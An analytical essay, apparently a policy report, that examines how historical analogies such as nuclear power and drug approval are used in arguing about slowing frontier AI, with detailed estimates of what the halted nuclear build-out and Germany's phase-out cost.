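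Something similar seems to have happened in 1965. Khong argues that analogies define what is at stake and help leaders predict the consequences of each option. According to a review quoted by the bookseller CeDe, his evidence is most convincing on how officials rejected options. Someone who thinks of AI as another nuclear power industry is likely to ask whether to regulate it or let it grow, while someone who thinks of it as a new drug will ask what tests it must pass before sale. Neither question leads naturally to Amodei's proposal to limit how fast AI systems improve their successors, because the proposal concerns work inside the laboratory.

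Decision-makers also neglect cases that point the other way. U.S. officials deciding whether to escalate in Vietnam in 1965 knew about the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu but gave it little weight. Even a well-chosen case can inspire too much confidence. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, a paper for the U.S. Defense Department's research agency, warns that people exaggerate how predictable an event is once they find a past parallel for it.

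### The stock of analogies for AI

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*. He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave), what it is for (a weapon, a new electricity) or what side effects it has (a pollutant).

Maas finds that analogies influence policy at five stages:

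- **Invention.** Engineers kept up their support for electric cars in the early 2000s partly because people had begun to call them computers on wheels.
- **Research on a technology's effects.** Comparing software code to legal text drew legal scholars into studying it.
- **The political agenda.** Campaigners won bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines by stressing the horror of the injuries, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".
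- **The making of policy.** Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops shaped the early debate on nanotechnology.
- **Laws and courts.** If judges treat a chatbot as a kind of search engine, its maker may escape liability for false statements that it would face if they treated the chatbot as an author.

Maas doesn't rank the 55 analogies, and he argues that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is reasonable for metaphors such as "black box", but an analogy used to predict a cost can be wrong, because the prediction can be. Most of the 55 could not support such a prediction. Calling AI a brain or an alien may affect how people feel about it, but it offers no past delay to study. Only a few of the analogies, such as nuclear weapons, electricity and the internal combustion engine, are to past technologies with a measurable history.

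The choice of category can still strongly influence which policies seem suitable. Maas points out that treating AI as a product makes product safety law look sufficient, even though that law does not address risks that arise during development. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation similarly compares two phrases. "An FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, suggests that a government agency should inspect and approve each application, while "an MPAA for AI", after the film industry's trade association, suggests that companies should regulate themselves. Both phrases obscure the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology used across most of the economy, rather than a single industry or a fixed set of products.

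The same essay describes Korea as the quagmire that some of Johnson's advisers wanted to avoid repeating, whereas in the notes on Khong's book Korea is a reason to escalate gradually. Because the war could support either lesson, citing it did not settle what to do.

### The several nuclear histories

Nuclear technology appears in arguments about governing AI more often than any other past technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology and sorts them into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

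The works draw on different events within nuclear history, and so do politicians and companies. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. A year later, others proposed a government program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in an attempt to get them before any other country. The table lists the main nuclear cases and the policies people usually derive from them.

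| Nuclear case | Usual lesson | Policy it suggests for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Manhattan Project | A government can win a race by concentrating money and talent | Speed up, under state direction |
| Postwar plans for international control | Rival powers will at least discuss giving up a dangerous technology | Put the most dangerous work under a single world body |
| The Nonproliferation Treaty and the IAEA | States can slow the spread of a technology by controlling its materials | Restrict advanced chips and inspect their use |
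| Safety rules for reactors | Operators can show in advance that risks stay below a set level | Require evidence of safety before developers proceed |
| Reactors that nobody built, or that closed early | Fear can deprive a country of useful power | Don't slow AI |

The same case can yield opposite advice. The postwar plans culminated in the failed Baruch Plan, under which an international organization would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Some works in Hatz's review cite the plan as proof that governments will consider radical ideas in a crisis. Others stress that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and conclude that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

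Critics often reject the nuclear analogy because AI is software, spreads easily and comes mainly from private companies. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close likeness. It can supply concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence to propose in 2025 that rival states could deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. It can also make bold proposals respectable or serve as a warning. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded in 2022 that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a powerful system. He argued that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work at the end. His argument counts against any plan in which a leading company uses its head start for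 safety work.

Hatz is persuasive on these uses, though her sample favors her conclusion. She included only works that used a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so nearly all the writers she reviewed already thought the comparison was worth making. She describes how they used the comparison but doesn't test how often their lessons were right, and she notes that a single history with a biased record is weak evidence.

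Using an analogy to estimate costs also requires more similarity between the two technologies than the uses Hatz defends. A cost figure carries over only if the factors that produced it are present in both, whereas a warning can apply even when the technologies are very different. None of her four problem areas covers the benefits that countries lost by not building reactors. Scholars who study the nuclear analogy and polemicists who say "look what we did to nuclear power" are largely discussing different parts of nuclear history.

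### Choosing a case to suit a conclusion

Opponents of delay choose cases in which caution did harm. From the New World blames activists for the law that created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which it says banned new plants for 50 years. (How much of the halt was due to regulation is disputed.) It also cites the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting for drugs, and the panic over genetically modified crops. It mentions no technology that people were right to fear, and infers from its examples that fear of any technology leads to authoritarian control.

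Supporters of restraint are just as selective. They cite social media, where governments acted late, and nuclear weapons, where the danger is undisputed, but few say much about medicines that arrived late. In 2024, Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and jointly restrict access to chips for countries that stayed out.

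In June 2026, Amodei called cars, airplanes and drugs the best analogy for present-day AI, because all are essential to the economy and can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which requires technical testing of aircraft. He also said that the most powerful systems may soon look less like airplanes and more like nuclear materials that could be made into weapons, and that stricter rules might then be necessary.

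In the same essay, Amodei criticizes drug regulation, which he fears will hold up medicines that AI discovers. Candidate drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the process, partly because regulators assume that most will fail or prove unsafe. He is thus using drug approval as a model for regulating AI while objecting to its effect on the drugs AI produces. He defends this by arguing that AI brings new dangers very quickly, while the drugs it designs may be safer and more predictable than today's. His position is coherent, but an opponent could still ask why an AI regulator would not develop the same habits as a drug regulator.

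It isn't clear how much such comparisons persuade the public. Blair and colleagues ran three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans, in which a president either did or did not justify a foreign policy with a historical analogy. The analogy raised agreement that the president had chosen the best strategy by an average of 7.4 percentage points. It worked better than an appeal to gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. An advocate may therefore gain little by citing history instead of giving another reasoned argument.

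Ghilani and colleagues found a much smaller effect on what people expect to happen. In two of their four experiments, participants read that the Second World War came from treating Germany too harshly at Versailles in 1919, or from treating it too gently at Munich. They then read an invented news article in which the United States took a hard or soft line with Iran. These experiments tested whether participants would expect worse results when American policy matched the mistake they had just read about. Across all four experiments, the lesson shifted predictions by only 0.08 standard deviations, rising to 0.24 among people who knew relatively little about the current situation. If knowledge matters in the same way for AI, the effect could be closer to 0.24, since few voters know much about how frontier models work.

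Neither set of experiments was about AI. The nearest evidence on AI comes from *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which collected 11,790 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 and grouped them under 20 headings. People's metaphors, together with how human, warm and competent they made AI seem, explained 21% of the variation in trust in AI and 18% of the variation in willingness to use it. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, but they may have chosen the word because they already distrusted it, and trusting a product is different from opposing a law. It is still unknown whether hearing about nuclear power or social media would change anyone's support for slowing AI.

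### Cases that never enter the stock

Even a person with no position would choose from a distorted set of cases, because a delay that prevents a disaster usually leaves nothing to see afterward. The US regulator declined to approve the sedative thalidomide, and Americans know what they escaped only because other countries sold it and thousands of children were born with malformed limbs. If every country had refused, thalidomide might now be cited as a drug that overcautious officials kept from patients.

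The same problem makes the costs of delay hard to see. Researchers can estimate what a country lost by not building reactors because other countries built them. They have no such comparison for a technology that everyone abandoned early, and people don't notice the loss of a medicine that no company tried to develop. A worldwide pause on AI would also be hard to judge, because there would be no country that had gone ahead to compare with.

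These two gaps have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger. The preference for remembering failures distorts the record more predictably. Suppose, for illustration, that governments delayed 50 technologies, of which 40 were safe and 10 would have caused disasters. If people remember half of the pointless delays but only one that prevented a disaster, they will recall 20 mistakes and one success. Delay will seem to have been a mistake about 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%.

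Now suppose that governments left another 50 technologies alone, and 10 of those did serious harm. People remember all 10, but only 10 of the other 40, because they take most of those for granted. Leaving a technology alone will then seem to go badly half the time, when the true figure is 20%. So one side can accurately list 20 foolish delays and the other 10 cases of foolish permissiveness, but neither list shows how often such decisions go wrong.

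Deliberate collections can have a similar flaw. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts looks for technologies that somebody could have profited from but did not pursue because of concerns about harm to others. It wants to learn under what circumstances such concerns can overcome strong incentives, and it aims to record the cause and the value given up in each case. The collection is useful to anyone who doubts that restraint is possible. But because it includes only cases of restraint, it can't show how often restraint succeeds, which would also require cases where people tried to stop a technology and failed. It also can't show which circumstances make the difference, since the same ones may have been present in the failures.

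### Whether the choice is all advocacy

Decision-makers sometimes choose a policy first and then look for a precedent, in which case this psychology may matter little. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* notes that political actors invoke lessons to sell policies they favor for other reasons, and occasionally rewrite the history to fit. Its example is again Vietnam. Supporters of later American interventions promoted an account in which that war had been winnable, and drew from it the lesson that the country should stay the course.

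Khong argued against the view that officials choose analogies only to persuade the public. He used evidence from their private deliberations, which suits this purpose because officials would have had little use there for an analogy chosen only for public persuasion. Interviews are weaker evidence, since officials may remember their reasons as better than they were. Gilovich's results support Khong's argument, because irrelevant comparisons swayed coaches and students who had no policy to promote.

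A test like Khong's is not yet possible for frontier AI because the private records of the White House and the laboratories are still closed. A weaker test is whether people report lessons that are inconvenient for them, and many do. Most of the works in Hatz's review that discuss an IAEA for AI, including some by its proponents, stress how poorly the model fits. Amodei uses drug approval as a model in an essay that also attacks it for being slow. From the New World fails this test, since every case it cites supports the same conclusion.

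Showing that someone chose a case for convenience does not refute their argument, because the case may still fit, but it does make the case weaker evidence. Suppose that delay did great harm for only one in five past technologies. An advocate who looks through ten of them at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one where it did, and an opponent is almost certain to find one where it didn't. Hearing that either of them has found an example should therefore barely change anyone's estimate. Knowing how many cases each of them looked at, and what happened in the others, would be more informative, which is why Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt wanted officials to follow set procedures before settling on an analogy.

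## Nuclear power: what the halted build-out cost and what halted it

People who cite nuclear power as an argument against slowing AI usually claim that countries lost many lives and a great deal of money by building so few reactors, and that regulation stopped them from building more. The evidence for the loss is good, at least where coal plants supplied the electricity instead. It is much harder to establish how much of the loss regulation caused, and only that share is relevant to judging the harm rules do.

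### From rapid orders to a standstill

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build reactors, and American utilities built them at a growing pace in the 1960s and 1970s. By 1985, 363 reactors were operating worldwide, 90 of them in the United States.

By then, though, reactors had become far slower and more expensive to build. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that American plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. The overnight cost (construction cost excluding interest) rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to as much as $11,000 for plants finished after 1979, in 2010 dollars.

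The industry's trouble began about a decade before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, although most people date it to that accident. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, finds that new requirements multiplied and licence reviews began to lengthen around 1970. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to carry out its own environmental reviews. Licensing stopped for 18 months while the commission complied. Construction permits had taken 14 months on average before the ruling. Applications already under review took 40 months, and later ones took 33. Congress then abolished the commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry, and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975.

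After Three Mile Island, the NRC paused licensing until February 1980, but the build-out was already ending. Apart from two reactors in Georgia, every reactor that American utilities have finished was under construction by 1978. In the 1980s nobody proposed new ones, and utilities abandoned many that were half built.

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 turned opinion against nuclear power in many other countries. Italians voted against it the following year, and Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. The number of reactors worldwide, which had climbed steeply for 25 years, grew only slowly afterwards.

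Germany's path was less direct. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) recounts how a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took power in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of the old ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the newest reactors' lives into the 2030s. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days, amid huge protests, Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on the extensions, and eight older reactors went offline for tests. By May the government had returned to the 2022 deadline, and those eight never restarted. The last German reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the war in Ukraine.

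Construction continued elsewhere. China has 61 reactors and nearly 40 more under construction, according to Fortune (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, now calls Europe's retreat from nuclear energy a "strategic mistake".

### Counting the deaths from other fuels

Most of the harm that researchers have measured from the halted build-out comes from burning coal, because coal smoke kills people whenever a plant runs and working reactors kill almost nobody. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied all the electricity that reactors produced in that period, about 95% of it from coal and 5% from gas. They then multiplied that electricity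 by the deaths each fuel causes per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) and subtracted the deaths from nuclear power itself.

The table gives their death rates. The last column applies them to a one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and so produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year.

| Fuel | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Range | Deaths a year for one reactor's output |
|---|---|---|---|
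| Coal | 28.7 | 7 to 114 | 226 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 | 0.7 to 11 | 22 |
| Nuclear | 0.07 | not given | 0.6 |

The estimate depends as much on what would have replaced nuclear power as on the number of reactors. If gas had replaced all of the nuclear electricity, the estimate would fall from 1.84 million to about 185,000. Kharecha and Hansen assume mostly coal because, they argue, coal plants resembled reactors in size, cost and how steadily they ran. This is reasonable for most of the period. Their rates leave out climate change and non-fatal illness, so the true harm may be greater.

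The 1.84 million figure counts deaths that existing reactors prevented, so citing it as the halt's death toll would be a mistake. Estimating that toll requires an estimate of how many more reactors countries would have built without the halt.

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary draft, compares how fast the number of reactors grew before and after Chernobyl in the 34 countries that have ever had one. After the accident, each country added about 0.3 fewer reactors a year, which comes to 389 missing reactors over 38 years.

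They then used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020 and found that the haze of fine particles over nearby cities fell by more than 15% when a nuclear plant opened. They converted this into life expectancy and multiplied by the local population to estimate that each plant saved about 816,000 years of life. On that estimate, the slowdown led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States.

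The draft warns that these figures "should not be interpreted literally", and there are good reasons to take the warning seriously:

- The method attributes everything that slowed construction after 1986 to Chernobyl. For the United States it implies 173 missing reactors, but American utilities had stopped starting new ones about eight years before the accident.
- The 389 is a count of reactors, while the 816,000 years is the effect of a whole plant, which often has two or more reactors. Multiplying them overstates the loss.
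- The calculation credits every missing reactor with the full benefit. If the shortfall built up evenly over 38 years, the average missing reactor would have run for only 19 of them.

Even a tenth of the estimate would be about 32 million years of life lost. But the estimate is too unreliable to establish more than the direction and rough importance of the effect.

The same draft describes another harm from substitutes. Countries that stopped building reactors kept their old ones running past their planned retirement, and old reactors have more accidents. Engineers expect between 3 and 60 cases of core damage per 100 million years of operation in the newest designs, compared with about 1,000 in the generation that includes Chernobyl and Fukushima. People wanted the halt for safety, but it left them living near less safe reactors, though also fewer of them.

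AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) makes a simpler calculation for the United States alone. It assumes that under different regulation nuclear power would supply a further 20% of American electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year. If that replaced coal, it would prevent about 20,000 deaths and about $30 billion in climate damage a year. If it replaced gas, it would prevent about 2,000 deaths and about $20 billion in climate damage a year.

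The financial saving depends on an assumption about what reactors could have cost. By one estimate, electricity from a new American reactor costs about $150 per megawatt-hour, and construction accounts for roughly 80% of that. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price, which would cut the construction cost from $120 to $30 and the total to $60. AI Impacts concludes that nuclear power could have been $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. Over 800 terawatt-hours, that would have saved $16 billion a year, but the saving compared with gas would have been almost nothing.

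The fuel an extra reactor would have replaced depends on the year. A reactor that opened in 1985 would probably have replaced much coal. But between 2010 and 2022, coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% to 20%, while gas rose from 24% to 40%. An extra reactor in 2022 might have replaced gas that was itself replacing coal. The figures of $16 billion and 20,000 deaths therefore describe the worst case for a decision made decades ago, and they get less accurate every year.

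### Germany's closures

Germany offers better evidence, because the government closed working reactors for a political reason on a known date. Jarvis and colleagues studied the ten of Germany's seventeen reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data on demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output to predict how much each plant would have produced each hour if the reactors had stayed open. They then compared these predictions with what the plants produced without the reactors.

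Coal plants and net imports made up most of the difference. The working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) brought the paper's figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year to a wide audience. The paper's published version (2022) lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. The earlier numbers still circulate, but the later ones are preferable. The working paper's figures also imply a value of roughly $8 million per life, and a lower value would shrink the total a good deal.

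A simple before-and-after comparison would miss most of this harm. German coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, because wind and solar capacity grew quickly. Had the reactors stayed open, the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal instead of nuclear. Wholesale electricity prices fell by about 40% over the same period, and the phase-out kept them from falling further. Meigs, who blames the closures for Germany's high energy prices, is right about the direction of the effect, but it isn't visible in the price trend alone.

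The closures also reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of waste to store, benefits that AI Impacts, drawing on the same study, values at about $0.2 billion a year. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) reports an estimate that up to 4,000 people could eventually die of radiation from that disaster. If the phase-out caused 1,100 deaths a year, it would have passed that total in less than four years. Germans could justify the closures on safety grounds only if they expected far more, or far worse, accidents than the evidence suggests. Many did, judging by a 2015 survey in which 81% of residents supported the phase-out.

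It is not clear how much of the loss to attribute to the panic after Fukushima, because the study compares the closures with a Germany that had no phase-out at all. Under the plan that the Greens had negotiated in a coalition a decade earlier, all the reactors would have closed by 2022 anyway, and some of the ten would presumably have closed before 2017, so part of the loss would have occurred without any accident. Either way, a political decision closed the reactors. It is much less clear why utilities across the United States stopped ordering new ones. Some states restricted new reactors by law, but no federal law banned them.

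### What regulation did to the cost of building

The most ambitious argument against American regulators concerns their standard for radiation, which is that exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Critics object that what counts as reasonable depends on what a plant can afford. In the argument Cochrane (2021) relays, any improvement that makes reactors cheaper lets regulators demand more safety, until nuclear power is again slightly more expensive than its rivals. Regulators are also said to demand more when energy prices rise but not to relent when prices fall. This would be a regulatory ratchet, in which rules tighten over time and rarely loosen.

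But if the ratchet worked as described, it should also have raised the cost of running reactors. Yet America's existing reactors produced electricity for about $34 per megawatt-hour in 2024, among the cheapest in the country. Electricity from new reactors, by contrast, costs two or three times as much as electricity from gas plants. ALARA may well have added to costs, but something else must explain why construction in particular became so expensive.

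Rule changes during construction are a better candidate. Pielke cites Charles Komanoff's count of guides to the designs and practices regulators would accept, which rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply with a new guide. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, in a 2016 history of reactor costs that Pielke also draws on, compared reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident with those under construction at the time and finished later. The later group had a median cost 2.8 times as high and took 2.2 times as long to build. These costs exclude interest, so the delay alone cannot account for the difference.

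The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the new rules. Projects that were already late because of bad management were more likely to be unfinished in March 1979, so they are overrepresented in the later group. Costs had also been rising for years before the accident. Even so, changing the requirements halfway through very likely added a great deal to the cost.

Another study that Pielke uses, by Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and design reviews, accounted for 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. New safety requirements create work for engineers and supervisors, but so does a badly organised building site, so the 72% doesn't measure how much of the increase regulation caused. The study also links the increase to a long decline in output per worker. Changes that the NRC required during construction explain part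 of that decline.

In the second part of his series, Pielke compares nuclear power with natural gas and argues that unequal federal rules explain much of the gap in construction costs. An applicant for a reactor licence pays $50 million to $100 million in fees before construction starts, while the developer of a gas project pays thousands of dollars. Environmental review takes three to five years for a reactor and 12 to 18 months for a gas project. Quality rules require reactor builders to document and trace every weld and cable. NRC staff estimated in 2010 that this adds 15% to 25% to construction costs.

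Pielke's figures allow a rough check. The two newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, or $15,700 per kilowatt including interest. Fees of $100 million come to $45 per kilowatt, and he estimates that three extra years of review add about $1,000 per kilowatt. If the quality rules raised the overnight cost by 15% to 25%, to $10,800 per kilowatt, they account for $1,400 to $2,200 of it. The three items total $2,500 to $3,200 per kilowatt, or between a sixth and a fifth of the full cost. His review figure is too high, because he charges interest on a project's whole $10 billion cost when the developer has spent only a little of it.

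That check leaves out rule changes during construction, which Pielke thinks did the most damage in the 1980s. But it suggests that the rules he can price do not explain why Vogtle cost about twenty times as much per kilowatt as a gas plant. A reactor is much more complicated than a gas turbine and would cost more to build even under the same rules. It makes up for this by using very little fuel.

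### What the rules bought

Regulation also had benefits, which a fair estimate of its cost should subtract. Benson found that a 1% longer operating licence review was associated with 0.4% fewer safety incidents per month once the reactor was running, controlling for the reactor's design, age and economic circumstances. Reviews averaged 21 months for reactors licensed before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 46 months for those under review when it was issued. If the relationship holds for an increase that large, the longer reviews were associated with about 27% fewer incidents.

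Benson does not claim to have shown that long reviews cause safe reactors. The incidents were also minor, and their number may be a poor guide to the chance of a meltdown. Still, the result counts against the view that the delays were pure waste, as does Linda Cohen's work from 1979, which he summarises. Cohen found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections from outside parties, but that hearings took 11 months longer when someone had raised questions about preventing or containing accidents. She concluded that the delays came mostly from regulators' own uncertainty about whether the reactors were safe, rather than from opponents' legal tricks.

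The rules also loosened at times. Reviews of operating licences became shorter again in the 1980s. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 capped some of the NRC's fees, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to limit the design changes it can demand during construction. Critics think the loosening has gone too far. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that it could expose the public to more radiation in order to power AI. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* notes that Trump fired an NRC commissioner without cause a few weeks after signing his orders, which raised doubts about the agency's independence.

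A defender of the ratchet theory could fairly reply that this reversal came more than four decades after Three Mile Island, when most of the damage was done, and that Congress has not written the limits on design changes into law. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that such reversals are slow because people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but not for blocking something that would have gone well. This incentive can keep a rule strict for a long time, but it evidently doesn't make loosening the rule impossible.

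### Gas, demand and the way Americans built

Utilities order a power plant when they expect to sell its electricity at a profit, so weak demand and cheap alternatives would have reduced reactor orders under any regulations. In the 1980s, interest rates were high and forecasters had lowered their estimates of future demand. Both hurt reactors more than other plants, because nearly all of a reactor's cost must be spent before it sells any electricity.

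The blogger transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, points to France, which built reactors faster and more cheaply than the United States and then stopped anyway. In 1988 French reactors ran at only 61% of capacity on average, because the country had more of them than it needed. A country that stops building for that reason loses very little. The United States never reached that point, since it still burned a lot of coal. But the coal plants already existed, and a utility would replace one early only if a new reactor cost less than continuing to buy coal.

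The attempted revival of the 2000s gives a clearer test, because the NRC licensed fourteen large reactors. According to AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, new subsidies led to four projects, of which utilities abandoned two during construction and finished two at Vogtle, late and far over budget. From the New World's claim that the agency banned new plants for 50 years is therefore false, at least for this period. The other reactors more likely never opened because of flat demand after the 2008 financial crisis, the fall in gas prices caused by fracking, and the builders' own failures. Cheap gas even closed reactors that were already running. Jacobs notes in *Big Tech's AI boom is reviving America's nuclear power debate* that the utility Entergy gave this reason for shutting the Palisades plant in Michigan.

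The post says that ranking over-regulation, gas and demand would be hard, and it does not try to. These causes also affect one another, since strict rules matter less when gas is so cheap that nobody wants a reactor, and cheap gas is less of an obstacle to nuclear power if reactors are cheap too.

American builders also caused some of their own problems. Several competing manufacturers sold dozens of designs, so almost every plant was the first of its kind and few lessons carried over to the next. South Korea settled on one standard design in 1984 and built it repeatedly. The country's overnight cost fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for a reactor begun in 1972 to $1,690 for two begun in 1997, before rising slightly for larger models. France built many nearly identical reactors in 65 to 90 months each, and its costs rose mainly when it moved to more complicated designs.

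Arnulf Grubler argued in 2010 that such cost increases were inherent in the technology, because each generation of reactors was larger and more complex than the last. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus countered that Japan and South Korea had made small improvements to stable designs and avoided an American-style rise in cost. These counterexamples show that the rise was avoidable, though Japan's is weaker because its costs roughly doubled from the 1980s on before levelling off.

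Pielke concludes from these comparisons that the American cost increase was a policy choice. That seems right, but "policy" here includes much more than safety rules. France and South Korea each had a single state-backed company that ordered, built and operated a long run of similar reactors. China has used state-owned developers and replaced expensive imported parts with domestic ones. Getting rid of rules would not by itself have let American utilities match this, because the industry would still have had many buyers, manufacturers and designs. The foreign examples show how cheaply a country can build reactors when its government organises the whole industry, but they don't show how cheaply American companies would have built them with fewer rules.

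Vogtle shows how hard it is to separate the effects of regulation from those of low demand. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, builders started with an incomplete design, received parts late and relied on workers who had never built a reactor. At times 40% to 80% of the components they tested failed. One could blame the inexperience on regulation, since no American had finished a new plant in decades and early rules helped cause that, or on low demand, which would have had the same effect. The crews did learn, since the second reactor at Vogtle cost less than the first.

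Fossil-fuel companies also contributed to the decline. Makarin and colleagues matched campaign donations to votes in Congress and found that members who received more money from fossil-fuel firms were more likely to vote against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but not before. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to give many more anti-nuclear speeches, while those sponsored by other unions did not. Some of the rules that people now attribute to overcautious regulators may have come from competitors who took advantage of public fear.

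### From the cost of absence to the cost of a rule

Suppose that regulation caused a third of America's shortfall in reactors, and that other causes explain the rest. This is an illustration, since nobody has measured the share. The yearly cost of the rules is then:

cost of the rules = a × Q × (c + h)

Here, a is the share of the shortfall that the rules caused, Q is the missing nuclear electricity, c is the substitute's extra cost per unit, and h is its extra harm. The table applies this to the AI Impacts estimate, with a equal to one third and deaths kept separate from money.

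| What nuclear power would have replaced | Cost of the missing reactors | Cost of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | $16 billion and 20,000 deaths | $5.3 billion and 6,700 deaths |
| Half coal, half gas | $8 billion and 11,000 deaths | $2.7 billion and 3,700 deaths |
| Gas | almost no money and 2,000 deaths | almost no money and 700 deaths |

Climate damage would add about $7 billion a year to the cost of the rules if the substitute was gas and $10 billion if it was coal.

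The relevant alternative is also likely to be a country with some nuclear regulation. If sensible rules would have caused half of the regulatory share anyway, excessive strictness accounts for a sixth of the headline figure, or $2.7 billion and 3,300 deaths a year with coal as the substitute. A critic of the NRC could reasonably say that this is still terrible, and that it would exceed 130,000 deaths over 40 years. But it is far below 20,000 deaths a year, and if gas was the substitute, the annual toll falls to a little over 300.

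Even the phrase "a third of the shortfall" makes sense only if the shortfall can be divided among its causes, and with construction costs it often can't. AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Suppose that regulation tripled the cost, from $1,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt, that poor organisation tripled it again, to $9,000, and that utilities build whenever the cost is below $4,000. Either removing the extra regulation or fixing the organisation would then bring the cost down to $3,000 and restore the whole build-out, so either cause could truthfully be blamed for the entire shortfall.

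If cheap gas now lowers the price at which utilities will build to $2,000, removing only the extra regulation still leaves a reactor at $3,000, and nobody orders one. Abolishing the rules would gain nothing, even though they are as burdensome as before. Abolishing them might therefore have gained a lot in the 1970s, when coal was the main rival, and little in the 2010s, when gas was. A single percentage for the whole half-century does not show this difference.

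The effects of early rules may also have grown over time. Until around 1970, according to AI Impacts, reactors became cheaper with each doubling of the amount built, as solar panels later did. If fewer orders meant less learning, a modest rule in 1972 that reduced orders could have kept costs high for decades, which would raise the share attributable to regulation. But any fall in orders, including one caused by weak demand, would have slowed learning in the same way. The argument therefore increases the likely importance of every early cause without establishing which mattered most.

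For Germany the calculation is much easier. The reactors already existed and were cheap to run, and the government decided to close them, so a is close to one, apart from whatever share belongs to the earlier phase-out plan. The case supports a strong claim that shutting down a safe, working technology while a dirtier one is still in use can cost several billion euros a year and probably cause hundreds of deaths or more. It provides little evidence about rules that make a new plant slower or more expensive to build.

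The American case involves rules of that kind, and it supports the weaker claim that changing requirements halfway through construction raised costs substantially, and that people died as a result where coal replaced the missing nuclear power. Anyone estimating the number of deaths has to state what share of the missing reactors the rules prevented and what people burned instead. If the share is between a sixth and a third, the AI Impacts estimate gives about 300 to 6,700 deaths a year.

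## Biotechnology: a short research pause, late crops and slow medicines

The biotechnology delays that people cite in the AI dispute differ widely in how much harm they did. The research pause of 1974 and 1975, when molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments, was short and probably did little harm. Delaying a single crop, Golden Rice, may have deprived people in India of more than a million years of healthy life, and holding up a vaccine for a few months during a pandemic may do even more harm.

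### The research pause of 1974 and 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces much of the early alarm to two graduate students in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. Janet Mertz planned an experiment that worried other scientists, who feared that DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumors in animals, might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Their concern led to a first conference at Asilomar, California, in 1973. John Morrow then cloned genes with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, which increased the excitement and the fear.

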